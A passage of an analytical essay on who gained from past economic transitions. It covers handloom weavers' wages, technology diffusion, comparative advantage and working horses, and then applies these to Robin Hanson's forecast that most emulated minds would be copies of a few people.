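| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% | |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% | |

In the good years around 1800, a weaver earned two or three times as much as a labourer. By some accounts, a family man could make 40 shillings in a four-day week. By the 1830s, weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for a fraction of that. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income had bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 but 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

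Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse mainly to the power loom, but the dates in the table make that hard to accept for the early years. By 1820 pay had already fallen by 59 percent, and power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Piece rates for muslin in Bolton had been falling since 1800, before there were any significant power-loom factories. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and the number of weavers kept rising as their pay fell. Competition from these newcomers probably caused much of the early fall. Power looms then completed the collapse, since by the mid-1820s one boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

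Few handloom weavers could move to better work. The factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Some weavers also refused factory work because they wanted to keep deciding when and how hard to work. Factory pay barely rose, from 121 pence a week in 1806 to 124 in 1820. Average pay across the whole cotton industry, the most innovative in the world, fell from 200 pence to 108 over the same period when handloom weavers are included. *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living*, a study of cotton workers from 1806 to 1850, finds that high rents and bad sanitation in the mill towns cancelled up to a quarter of what factory workers had gained by 1850. It finds no improvement for cotton workers as a whole, including handloom weavers, until the 1840s.

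Other workers did not share the weavers' fate. In Lancashire, building labourers, farm labourers and weavers all earned about the same in 1770. By the middle of the nineteenth century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers, while farm labourers had barely gained. Allen thinks the whole debate over living standards in this period comes down to the destruction of hand trades. If so, an average that shows a pause hides the fact that some workers were slowly getting ahead while others lost their livelihood.

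Allen also argues that high pay encouraged mechanisation. Early power looms were clumsy, so a mill owner would buy one only if the labour it saved was expensive, as it was during the weavers' good years. He makes the same argument about spinning, but Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, found no sign that hand spinners had been highly paid.

### Why wages caught up

Allen attributes the later rise to Britain accumulating enough capital to end a shortage. In his model, new technology lets each worker use more machinery and buildings. At first there aren't enough of these, so their owners can earn more from them, and the rate of profit climbs from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invest part of their profits. Once the stock of capital has caught up with the technology, further investment mainly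 makes labour scarcer relative to capital, and wages rise with output. Growth in capital per worker did speed up at about the right time, adding 0.13 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1800–1830 and 0.37 in 1830–1860.

However, if Crafts is right that labour's share never fell, Allen's model explains a fall that did not happen. We would instead need to explain why food was expensive. According to one older account, the causes were bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports until 1846, and cheap American grain then raised real wages after 1870. Allen sets this account aside because his model fits the record without it, but that is a weak reason, since two explanations can fit the same six or seven decades.

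Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of technology and on who had power. Textile machines mostly took over work that people had been doing. The railways, from the 1830s, created new kinds of work and paid well for it, partly because managers could not watch employees spread out along a line. American methods of making goods from standard parts reached Britain later. A superintendent at Samuel Colt's gun factory reckoned that they halved the labour needed but required first-class workers on the highest pay. In his 2017 paper, Allen moves some way towards this view, writing that new high-productivity jobs were presumably the immediate cause of the wage rise.

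Their political argument is that workers get little of what they produce when they cannot vote or bargain. Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and in 1819 the Manchester authorities used force to break up a rally of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, recognised trade unions in 1871, and later in the 1870s repealed the laws that made it a crime for workers to walk out on an employer.

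These dates are too late for politics to have started the rise in real wages, which most scholars think began in the late 1830s or the 1840s, but they fit the second half of the rise much better. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61 percent a year and output per worker by 1.03 percent, so wages were catching up with output after lagging behind it. Cheap grain arrived in the same decades, and the wage series alone can't separate its effect from that of the unions.

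### Was industry more equitable than farming?

Measured by descendants, the gains were widely shared. People outside Western Europe make up about the same share of humanity as they did in 1500, whereas Western Europe's foragers fared far worse by this measure. The main exception is the Indigenous population of the Americas, whose losses began long before industrialisation.

Shares of world output show the same pattern, though less strongly. Western Europe and its settler offshoots produced about 18 percent of world output in 1500 and a little over half in 1913, which left everyone else with a relative gain of 0.56. In early farming societies output followed population, so the nearest comparison is again the foragers' relative gain of 0.11 to 0.21.

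Industrialisation also compares well with farming on absolute living standards. Farming worsened people's health for thousands of years. Britain's cotton workers waited about half a century for their living standards to improve, which was too late for many of the spinners and weavers who had lost their trades. Life expectancy almost everywhere is now far higher than it was anywhere in 1800.

The gap in income per person, by contrast, widened. When nearly everyone farmed, the average person in a rich region had perhaps three or four times as much as the average person in a poor one. Under industry the gap passed ten to one, and between Britain and Africa it was still widening in 2008. Political influence also became more concentrated at first. By 1913 a handful of European states ruled much of Asia and nearly all of Africa, and this lasted until the colonies won independence after 1945. Nobody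 can measure how political power was divided between foragers and early farmers, so there is no evidence for Hanson's ranking if influence means political power.

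## How do copying and specialisation spread the gains?

In his June 2008 blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson gave three reasons why the gains from each transition might have spread more widely than those from the one before. The economy took fewer generations to double. People got better at sharing information by means other than their genes, so a new way of life could spread without its inventors replacing everyone else. Groups also came to depend on one another over larger areas, which made it harder for one group to displace the rest.

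Hanson's 2016 book drops the argument from generations. He had already warned in 2008 that this argument was sensitive to generation times, which would change enormously for minds that people could duplicate like files. The book also replaces information sharing with the ability of latecomers to copy first movers, and interdependence with specialisation and complementarity, which means that one party's work becomes more valuable when another party produces more. In 2008 Hanson took the original trends to suggest only moderate inequality in the next transition, but in the book he forecasts a return to greater inequality.

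Of the three causes, Hanson gave information the most weight. In a 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he attributed the narrower winning margins in farming and industry mainly to information becoming "much leakier".

### Fewer generations in each doubling

If a generation lasts 25 years, the number of generations in each doubling falls steeply from era to era.

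| Era | Doubling time | Generations per doubling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 10,000 |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 40 |
| Industry, by output | 15 years | 0.6 |
| Industry, by population | 70 years | 2.8 |

The last row uses the population growth of recent centuries, taken from Hanson's 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* This is the fairer comparison because the forager and farmer economies grew only about as fast as their populations.

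The number of generations matters because a group needs many of them to outbreed its neighbours. If first movers raise 1 percent more surviving children per generation than other people, their numbers grow by about 3 percent relative to everyone else's in 2.8 generations and by about 50 percent in 40. In 10,000 generations they replace everyone else. So if a head start always lasts one doubling time, it changes the population's ancestry less in each later era.

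Luck also compounds over generations. In *Natural Genocide*, another post from 2008, Hanson modelled a population of constant size. In each round, the population splits into two halves, a misfortune kills half the people in one of them, and copies of people from the other half replace them. A lineage living entirely in one half either loses half its members or grows by half, with equal chances. Its average size stays the same, but one loss and one gain turn 100 people into 75 (100 × 0.5 × 1.5). Hanson assumed that lineages are less concentrated than this, which halves the effect, and found that the median lineage shrinks by half every ten rounds. After 100 rounds, a lineage of 1,000 people has probably died out.

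Population growth can keep up a lineage's numbers despite these losses. Farming populations doubled every thousand years, so a lineage that suffered less than one such round a century could expect to survive indefinitely. But its share of the population still halves every ten rounds, and relative gain depends on shares. The model also leaves out marriage between lineages, which lets some of a losing lineage's ancestry survive among the winners.

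This argument doesn't apply to incomes or influence, since a factory owner's fortune can multiply many times within one generation. It also holds only if a head start lasts about the same number of doublings in every era, which depends on how fast others copy.

### How large a lead does slow copying give?

Suppose first movers double in size every *D* years, latecomers still living the old way double every *E* years, and copying takes *L* years. During the delay the first movers double *L*/*D* times and the latecomers *L*/*E* times. Relative to the latecomers, the first movers therefore grow by a factor of

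2^(*L*/*D* − *L*/*E*)

After that, both grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant. The table applies the formula to farming and industry, with two delays for each. The delays are illustrative because nobody has measured a single copying time for a whole way of life.

| Transition | *L* (years) | *D* (years) | *E* (years) | First movers' doublings | Relative growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
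| Farming | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Farming, slower copying | 3,000 | 1,000 | 250,000 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Industry | 50 | 15 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Industry, faster copying | 15 | 15 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The first movers' advantage depends on how many times the economy doubles before others copy them. Copying takes 1,000 years in the first farming case and 50 in the first industrial case, but the industrial leaders gain about five times as much because the economy doubled every 15 years instead of every 1,000. Growth sped up about 67-fold, so copying had to speed up by more than that for the advantage to shrink. A shorter delay in years is therefore not enough to produce Hanson's trend.

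The longer delay may be more realistic for farming in parts of Europe, where its spread stopped for about 3,000 years at the line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. For industry, Maddison's estimates allow a rough check. Western Europe and its settler offshoots went from about 18 percent of world output in 1500 to a little over half in 1913. Their output grew about fivefold relative to everyone else's, a lead of 2.3 doublings. That falls between the two farming cases, so it can't show whether latecomers copied industry faster than farming when the delay is measured in doublings. Part of the fivefold gain came from conquest and emigration.

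The formula leaves out two possibilities. Once latecomers start copying, they can grow faster than the leaders, as China has, and so narrow the gap. Or they may never copy, in which case the leaders' advantage grows until the leaders run out of room to expand. Hanson's account of the rise of humans resembles the second case, because a useful mutation can spread only through the descendants of those who carry it.

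### How long countries took to copy

Before industrialisation, many techniques failed to reach large parts of the world for thousands of years. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) reports scores for each region in 1500 based on which of 24 advanced technologies of the day its people had, with 1 meaning all of them. Europe averaged 0.87, Asia 0.66, Africa 0.32 and the Americas 0.14. Living standards differed far less, as one would expect in farming societies where better techniques mostly led to larger populations.

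*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures this delay for the industrial era, covering 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It separates the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, from how intensively the country then used it.

Their data mostly record quantities, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of telephones, and often miss the year in which a country got its first one, so they inferred the lag from the shape of the growth curve. In their model, use of a new technology rises quickly at first, because each improved version adds a lot when there are few others, and then settles into steady growth. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently. The height of the curve, after allowing for the country's income, gives the intensity of use. The method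 produced plausible and precise lags for 1,189 of the 1,841 country-technology pairs.

| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag (years) | Typical intensity of use (Western average = 100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
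| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 | 47 |

Adoption lags fell everywhere, and they fell fastest where they had been longest. On the fitted trend, a technology invented in 1820 took 37 years to reach a typical Western country (counting Japan as Western) and 79 years to reach a typical country elsewhere. A technology invented in 1980 took about 11 and 14 years, respectively. The gap between the groups shrank from about 42 years to less than 4.

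If economies double every 15 years, that is a fall from 2.8 doublings to about a quarter of one. The 2.8 is too high because economies grew more slowly in the nineteenth century, but even with a doubling every 35 years it would be 1.2. Either way, copying has sped up more than growth has, as Hanson's explanation requires. But this evidence comes from the industrial era, so it can't show whether industrial latecomers copied faster than the foragers who met farmers.

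The income gap widened even though technologies arrived faster. Comin and Mestieri estimate that average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. They attribute this to differences in how intensively countries used the technologies. On their trend, non-Western countries used inventions from 1820 at 55 percent of the Western level and inventions from 1980 at 25 percent. Their growth model, which included both adoption lags and intensity of use, reproduced about three-quarters of the widening. Lags accounted for much of the widening in the nineteenth century, and intensity accounted for it in the twentieth.

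The trend in intensity is much less regular than the trend in lags. The date of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation in intensity outside the West, and the table shows a smaller gap with the West for the internet than for the car, which is a century older. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why countries use a technology so little. Bad roads, expensive credit, taxes and firms protecting an older product could all keep use low.

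Their handbook chapter reports that Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a 41-year delay in use, even though Uruguay had had electricity for generations. Latecomers can copy almost every technology the leaders have and still produce far less.

### Skills, secrets and patents

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, and economists have several explanations. One is that people learn about a technology only from those who already use it, and early on there are few users to learn from. Another is that buyers differ in how much the technology would cost or earn them, so those with the most to gain adopt it first, even if everyone already knows about it. Better communication speeds up copying under the first explanation but does little under the second.

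Japan is a good test of how much access to technical information matters. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages for technical books. In 1870, 84 percent of them were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic could have found 71 technical books. Japanese readers were hardly better off, and their language lacked words for many of the new machines.

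The Japanese government produced a technical dictionary and paid for translations on a huge scale. Government employees made up 74 percent of the translators. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese. Exports changed at almost the same time. In 1883, a generation after Japan opened to trade, 80 percent of its exports were still unprocessed goods such as raw materials. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled.

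Many other things were changing in Japan, so Juhász and colleagues looked at which industries grew. They compared the wording of each industry's technical manuals with that of British patents from 1780 to 1852 to see which industries could benefit most from British inventions. Those industries grew faster in Japan, but only after the translations. They also grew faster in countries where people spoke one of the four main technical languages, but generally not in other poor regions. They conclude that technical knowledge in a language people can read was probably necessary for industrialising, though not sufficient. Japan is their only case of a country gaining access to this knowledge suddenly, but railways and banks do not easily explain the timing or the pattern across industries, since many countries acquired them without industrialising.

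Deliberate secrecy seems to have been a weaker barrier. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had managed an English cotton mill, sailed to America anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery there largely from memory. A reader replying to *Outside View of Singularity* pointed out that farming and industrial methods were hard to hide because others could work out how they functioned, whereas a company can keep software on its own computers.

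Patents delay copying by law, but they also help it. A British inventor had to file a description that others could study, and the patent had no force abroad. It normally lasted 14 years, a little less than one doubling time at the industrial pace, so even if a whole transition had depended on one patent, the formula would give its owner less than a twofold lead.

### What both sides gain from trade

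Latecomers who can't copy the leaders may still gain by trading with them. Suppose a leader can make 12 metres of cloth or grow 6 kilograms of grain in a day, while a latecomer can make 2 metres or grow 4 kilograms. The leader is better at both, but gives up 2 metres of cloth for each kilogram of grain it grows, while the latecomer gives up only half a metre. Economists say the latecomer has a comparative advantage in grain.

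The leader and the latecomer each want 2 kilograms of grain a day and as much cloth as they can get. If the latecomer grows only grain, the leader makes only cloth, and they trade 1 metre of cloth for each kilogram of grain, both end up with more cloth than they would without trade.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 kg grain, 8 m cloth | 2 kg grain, 10 m cloth |
| Latecomer | 2 kg grain, 1 m cloth | 2 kg grain, 2 m cloth |
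| Total | 4 kg grain, 9 m cloth | 4 kg grain, 12 m cloth |

Suppose a new loom lets the leader make 24 metres of cloth a day. The leader would now have to give up 4 metres of cloth, instead of 2, to grow a kilogram of grain, so the latecomer can ask for more cloth in exchange for the same grain. Through this effect, called complementarity, one party's invention can enrich another that has copied nothing.

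A different invention has the opposite effect. If the leader learns to grow 24 kilograms of grain a day instead of 6, and still makes 12 metres of cloth a day, the leader gives up half a metre of cloth for each kilogram of grain, the same as the latecomer. Neither has a reason to trade, so the latecomer is back to 1 metre of cloth a day. Whether specialisation spreads the gains therefore depends on what the leaders get better at.

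Voluntary trade cannot leave people such as the latecomer worse off than providing for themselves, as long as they keep the land and tools to do it. A worker who owns neither has no such fallback. If a machine can grow 4 kilograms of grain a day at a cost of 1 kilogram, no landowner will pay a worker more than 1 kilogram for growing the same amount. Someone who needs 2 kilograms a day to live will starve on that wage. The example above does not show this danger because it has only one leader, whose time is scarce. When owners can add another machine whenever it is profitable, the wage cannot rise above the machine's cost.

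### Why trade did not save the horse

Working horses got through more than a century of industrialisation before they hit this ceiling. According to *learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, some people expected demand for horses to fall when England began building canals on a large scale around 1750, because a horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart. But cheap transport increased trade so much that demand held steady or grew.

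The railways took over some of the horses' work on long journeys. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and by 1833 only one did. But the railways also made horses more valuable for short journeys, because goods and passengers travelling by train had to be carried to and from the stations. The number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

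The internal combustion engine eventually replaced working horses. England had 3.25 million of them at the peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to a passage by the economic historian Gregory Clark in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. By 1960, the number in the United States had fallen 85 percent from its peak. The change took decades because early tractors were huge and could not work among growing crops. In 1940, most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

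An example in the essay shows that horses never lost their comparative advantage. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. Ploughing an acre with the horse means forgoing 5 ton-miles of hauling, compared with 10 for the tractor, so the horse should plough. A farmer with 3 acres to plough can then haul 30 ton-miles with the tractor instead of 20, which makes the horse worth 10 ton-miles a day.

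A horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day is worth keeping only if that work sells for more than the horse's upkeep. Say a ton-mile sells for 10 cents and upkeep costs 60 cents a day, half of it for feed. The horse brings in a dollar a day, so its owner keeps it. Then engines cut the price of haulage to 4 cents a ton-mile and also halve the price of feed. The horse now brings in 40 cents a day and costs 45, so it is no longer worth keeping. As Clark wrote, there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept working, but that wage did not pay for the feed.

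The price of hay in the United States fell by half between 1910 and 1930. A reader asked why cheaper feed had not kept horses in work, since tractors made farming cheaper too. The essay's author replied that feed may have been half of a horse's upkeep or less, and that tractors did not lower the cost of stables, vets or the farmer's time. This makes the comparison with people less direct, because a technology that lowered every cost of living might lower the subsistence wage (the pay that just keeps a worker alive) as fast as it lowered earnings.

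As tractors replaced horses and mules on American farms, the animals' numbers must have fallen largely because owners stopped breeding replacements, rather than because they killed the animals they had. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and only 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to inspected slaughterhouses.

Unlike horses, people can own land and machines, learn another trade and vote. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that comparative advantage will leave most workers with useful tasks even if robots become far more capable. But the example of the horse shows that having a useful task does not guarantee a living wage. Mokyr and his colleagues also concede, as quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, that by many estimates wages took "longer than an average working lifetime" to reflect productivity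 during the Industrial Revolution.

### When is it costly to displace others?

Dependence protects latecomers if the leaders would lose more by removing them than they would gain from their land. In the cloth and grain example, trade is worth 2 metres of cloth a day to the leader. Suppose the leader's people drove the latecomer out and settled one of their own on the land, who could grow 6 kilograms of grain a day instead of the latecomer's 4. If the settler had to stop weaving, the leader's people would give up 12 metres of cloth for 6 kilograms of grain, worth 6 metres at the old price. If the settler were a grown child with no land and no other work, all 6 kilograms would be a gain, worth more than the gain from trade.

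Europe's early farmers were closer to the second situation. Their numbers were growing, they needed land for their children, and they probably bought little from foragers that they could not produce themselves. But Britain's mill owners needed cotton that would not grow in Britain and far more customers than lived there. This is consistent with Hanson's growth curves, in which farming competed with foraging but industry and farming made each other more valuable.

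Hanson's evidence for interdependence is that Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a lot on everyone else. He infers that the whole region was the real unit of the industrial revolution. But copying would explain the same facts just as well, because Britain's neighbours could most easily read its manuals, hire its mechanics and visit its mills.

Interdependence explains who left descendants during industrialisation better than it explains who got the income or influence. Lancashire relied on cotton picked by enslaved people in America, which gave their owners a reason to keep them alive and working but no reason to pay or free them. In India, Britain wanted taxes, crops and customers, and Indians remained the country's population but lost political power and much of their textile industry. In much of North America and Australia, settlers wanted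 the land and brought in other people to work it, and the existing inhabitants lost nearly everything.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether groups will continue to depend on trade with one another. Hanson thought futurists overestimate how self-sufficient any group can be. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, he argued, but so are groups that trade with the whole world, and they remain far ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers do most hard calculations on their own general-purpose chips, even though special-purpose hardware elsewhere could do many of them faster and sending data costs almost nothing. He expected human operators to run larger and larger automated systems and, in some cases, eventually to disappear from them. Hanson replied that automation need not make anyone self-sufficient, because each group could automate a different stage of production and buy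 the rest. Both could be right, since automated producers might depend heavily on one another without needing to hire people.

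## Why might most emulated minds be copies of very few people?

Latecomers to farming and industry could copy a tool or a method, but each new user still had to learn it. In Hanson's em economy, an employer could copy the worker as well. A copy of a trained em would have the same skills and memories of training, and could start work at once. Hanson told Gizmodo that someone could train one em to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies, all of them good lawyers.

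Human workers who are merely good keep their jobs partly because the best worker can fill only one post. If a city buys 2 million hours of legal work a year and its best lawyer can work about 2,000 of them, the city needs roughly a thousand lawyers, however brilliant the best one is. Copies of an em could each do different work, unlike recordings of a star singer, which can reach millions of people but only repeat the same performance.

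Small differences in ability then turn into huge differences in numbers of copies. Suppose an em costs 100 an hour to run, and in one job copies of Ann bring in 102 an hour while copies of Ben bring in 100. Employers profit from every copy of Ann, so they add more until competition pushes the price of the work down by 2 percent. Ann's copies now just cover their costs and Ben's lose 2 an hour, so Ann's copies get all the jobs even though she is only 2 percent better.

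Hanson concludes that most ems would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to em jobs, whose ability and drive he compares to those of Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. All the copies of one person form a clan, which he expects to act as an organisation too. A clan would be legally responsible for its members' actions, regulate them to protect its reputation, and advise each one using the experience of millions of near-identical copies.

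### A gain of seven million times

If 1,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people were the originals for 90 percent of all ems, each would go from one 8.2-billionth of the population to an average of 0.09 percent of the ems. That is a relative gain of about 7.4 millionfold, compared with perhaps twelve- or thirteenfold for Europe's first farmers.

Most of that difference arises because the winning group is so small. Everyone else's share falls from nearly 100 percent to 10 percent, a relative gain of 0.10, while the lowest estimate for Europe's foragers was 0.11. Measured by the losers' relative gain, the em transition would be barely more unequal than the arrival of farming in western Europe.

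The average is misleading, though, because most people would be in Ben's position in every job. The remaining 10 percent of ems would therefore probably come from a limited number of runners-up, leaving nearly all of humanity with no em descendants. The foragers' surviving lines also spread through marriage with farmers, but each em has a single original, so a person nobody scans can't gain a share later.

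It is also unclear what to count. Most ems in Hanson's scenario are temporary copies that end after a short task. One reader of his blog objected that such copies would start and stop like software calls, which would make a census meaningless. Counting hardware avoids some of the difficulty. Hanson assumes that an em's running cost is proportional to its speed, so a clan of a thousand ems at 1,000 times human speed uses about as much hardware, and does about as much thinking, as a clan of a million at human speed. A headcount would make the second clan a thousand times larger.

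### How large would the largest clan be?

A thousand clans could be nearly equal in size, or one could be far larger than the rest. In a 2012 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson approached this question by looking at cities, firms and brands, whose sizes roughly follow power laws. The tail power is the exponent that measures how fast very large sizes become rare. If the tail power is 2, a quarter as many groups exceed a given size when that size is doubled. If it is 1, half as many do, and if it is one half, about 71 percent as many do.

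The lower the power, the more the largest groups hold. In a smooth power law with tail power *a*, the clan ranked *r* has *r*^(−1/*a*) times as many members as the largest clan. With 1,000 clans, the largest one's share of all ems is therefore

1 / (1 + 2^(−1/*a*) + 3^(−1/*a*) + … + 1000^(−1/*a*))

At a power of 1, the sum in the brackets is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1000, or about 7.49, so the largest clan holds 13 percent.

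| Tail power | Share of largest clan | Share of ten largest | Clans needed to make up half | Smallest clan, if there are a trillion ems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 262 | 510 million |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 24 | 130 million |
| 1/2 | 61% | 94% | 1 | 610,000 |

A power of 1 is called Zipf's law. Hanson explains in *Inequality Math*, on Overcoming Bias, that under this law every doubling of size contains the same number of people. For example, cities of 100,000 to 200,000 together hold as many people as cities of one to two million. The number of clans matters much less than the power. With 300 clans instead of 1,000, the largest would hold 16 percent at a power of 1 and still 61 percent at a power of one half.

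Hanson used a study of brands as a guide to competition within a single line of work. The study covered 506 food brands in a large urban market in the southwestern United States and 665 sporting goods brands nationwide, in 91 product categories. Of the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate, 83 percent had a tail power below 1, which means that a few big brands had most of the sales. No brand had more than 75 percent. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way.

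That is weak support for a forecast about minds. The categories had about 13 brands each, the study left out any brand with less than 1 percent of sales, and nearly half the categories gave no significant estimate. Some of a brand's sales also come from advertising and shelf space, which have no clear counterpart in a clan.

Even if a single clan dominated each occupation, it could be a different clan in each one. Suppose there are 100 occupations whose sizes follow Zipf's law, so that the largest employs 19 percent of all ems. A clan with 61 percent of that occupation and no members elsewhere would make up 12 percent of ems. To pass a third, it would need the same share of about the ten largest occupations. This fits Hanson's judgement that probably no clan would hold more than a third of all ems. In the formula above, the largest of 1,000 clans reaches a third when the tail power falls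 to about 0.72.

Hanson's ceiling depends on something stopping a successful clan from moving into other jobs. He infers that firms are handicapped by handling too many product categories. A clan might not have this problem, because separate employers could train copies of the same original as lawyers, engineers and accountants without anyone managing the whole clan. The clan's main limit would be the original's aptitude.

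### Why copies rise and fall together

Hanson expects clans to differ greatly in size because a clan's members would tend to succeed or fail together. In another Overcoming Bias post from the same day, he gave surnames a tail power of about 2 and attributed this to people who share a name mostly prospering or failing separately. Suppose each of 10,000 people is equally likely to gain or lose 10 percent. If their outcomes are independent, the group's total typically changes by about 0.1 percent. If all 10,000 are copies of one worker whose skill has just become more or less useful, the total changes by 10 percent. Repeated changes of that size can make a few groups enormous.

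Hanson thought inequality between groups had also risen from one era to the next. Foragers had no large settlements, farming made big cities and nations possible, and industry added big firms. He estimated that cities, nations and firms all now have a tail power near 1.

A reader pointed out that earlier societies had far fewer people and firms, so Zipf's law would predict no cities or firms of modern size. Without data on how many there were of each size, we can't infer from the absence of such large cities and firms that the tail power was higher. Present-day estimates of the power also vary. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws*, Hanson lists 1.37 for cities and 1.4 for species in a genus, while the 2012 posts have 1 for cities and 2 for species. With 1,000 clans, a power of 1.37 would give the largest clan 5 percent of ems instead of 13 percent. A power of 0.8, which Hanson lists for the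 followers of religions, would give it 26 percent.

### Would a thousand minds be varied enough?

Hanson believes that a few hundred to a thousand originals would provide all the variety the em economy needs, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book. That number is plausible because the United States government's standard classification has 867 detailed occupations. Picking the best original for each would give fewer than a thousand people, and even fewer if some were the best in several occupations.

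Real jobs are narrower than those categories, but training can supply much of the variety they require. One copy of Ann could study tax law and another criminal law. These copies would diverge, and Hanson doubts that anyone could easily merge what they had learned into a single mind. He also writes in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that an em chosen for its average performance over many tasks may be much worse at each of them than the best em for that task. This favors keeping many trained versions of Ann, but only sometimes justifies scanning another person.

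Hanson expects that employers will usually copy whole teams, so someone who makes four colleagues more productive might end up with more copies than someone who does more work alone. Copying whole teams could also protect weaker members from being replaced, because duplicating a team that works well is cheaper and safer than finding out whether someone new would fit in.

Some work benefits from people who think differently. Suppose each adviser is right 70 percent of the time. Nine identical copies with the same information will mostly make the same mistakes, so a vote among them is still right about 70 percent of the time. If the nine advisers come from different clans and err independently, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. With 25 such advisers, it is right 98 percent of the time. Employers would thus have good reason to hire from dozens of clans, but very little reason to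 hire from millions.

Employers might also worry about a fault that every copy shares, such as a blind spot or a weakness that a swindler could exploit a billion times. Banana growers have faced a similar danger. The export trade relied on one clone, Gros Michel, until a soil fungus ruined its plantations in the mid-twentieth century. Growers then switched to the Cavendish, a group of closely related clones that resisted the fungus, because they valued uniform fruit more than safety. The Cavendish now supplies nearly all exported bananas, even though a newer strain of the fungus attacks it. Employers of ems could avoid much of this risk by using three or four clans, which would limit the largest clan's share without helping most of humanity.

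### Willing workers and Shulman's superorganisms

Obedience, as well as talent, might determine who gets copied. The economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why, if only a tiny, hand-picked group provides the originals, they wouldn't be the most "robot-like" humans. In a second Econlib post he argued that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the copies' circumstances. He thought most people would not see ems as human, so a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little personality. Caplan was attacking Hanson's picture of ems as recognisable people. His objection changes who would benefit from the copying, but ems would still be copies of very few people.

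Employers could insist on a rare temperament without giving up much skill. If one person in a thousand had it, and it were unrelated to ability, there would still be 8.2 million candidates, and the most skilled of them would rank about thousandth in the world.

A willingness to let copies of oneself end could be an especially valuable trait. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save an em's state at its most alert, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is finished, so that no copy gets tired or bored. If an ordinary em does useful work for 8 hours in 24, at an average of 70 percent of its best, the same hardware running only fresh copies would produce 4.3 times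 as much (24 divided by 5.6). Shulman thinks the method could multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

Superorganisms could also improve their members by experiment. They might give thousands of copies different kinds of education, use the best performers as templates for the next round, and delete the rest. Shulman argues that in a market where pay only just covers hardware, even a modest advantage would let such a group outbid other ems for the hardware they need to exist. He thinks superorganisms could easily become a majority of all ems in an unregulated market.

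Some people might accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view may regard the deletion of a copy that has run for an hour as the loss of an hour's memories. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

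Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ordinary contracts could secure most of these gains. An em could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its own expenses. He argued that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups, and that using only brief copies of one central em would slow innovation. He accepted that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of the same intensively trained em, and that this would help them cooperate a little, but he saw no reason for such groups to grow as large as a whole civilisation.

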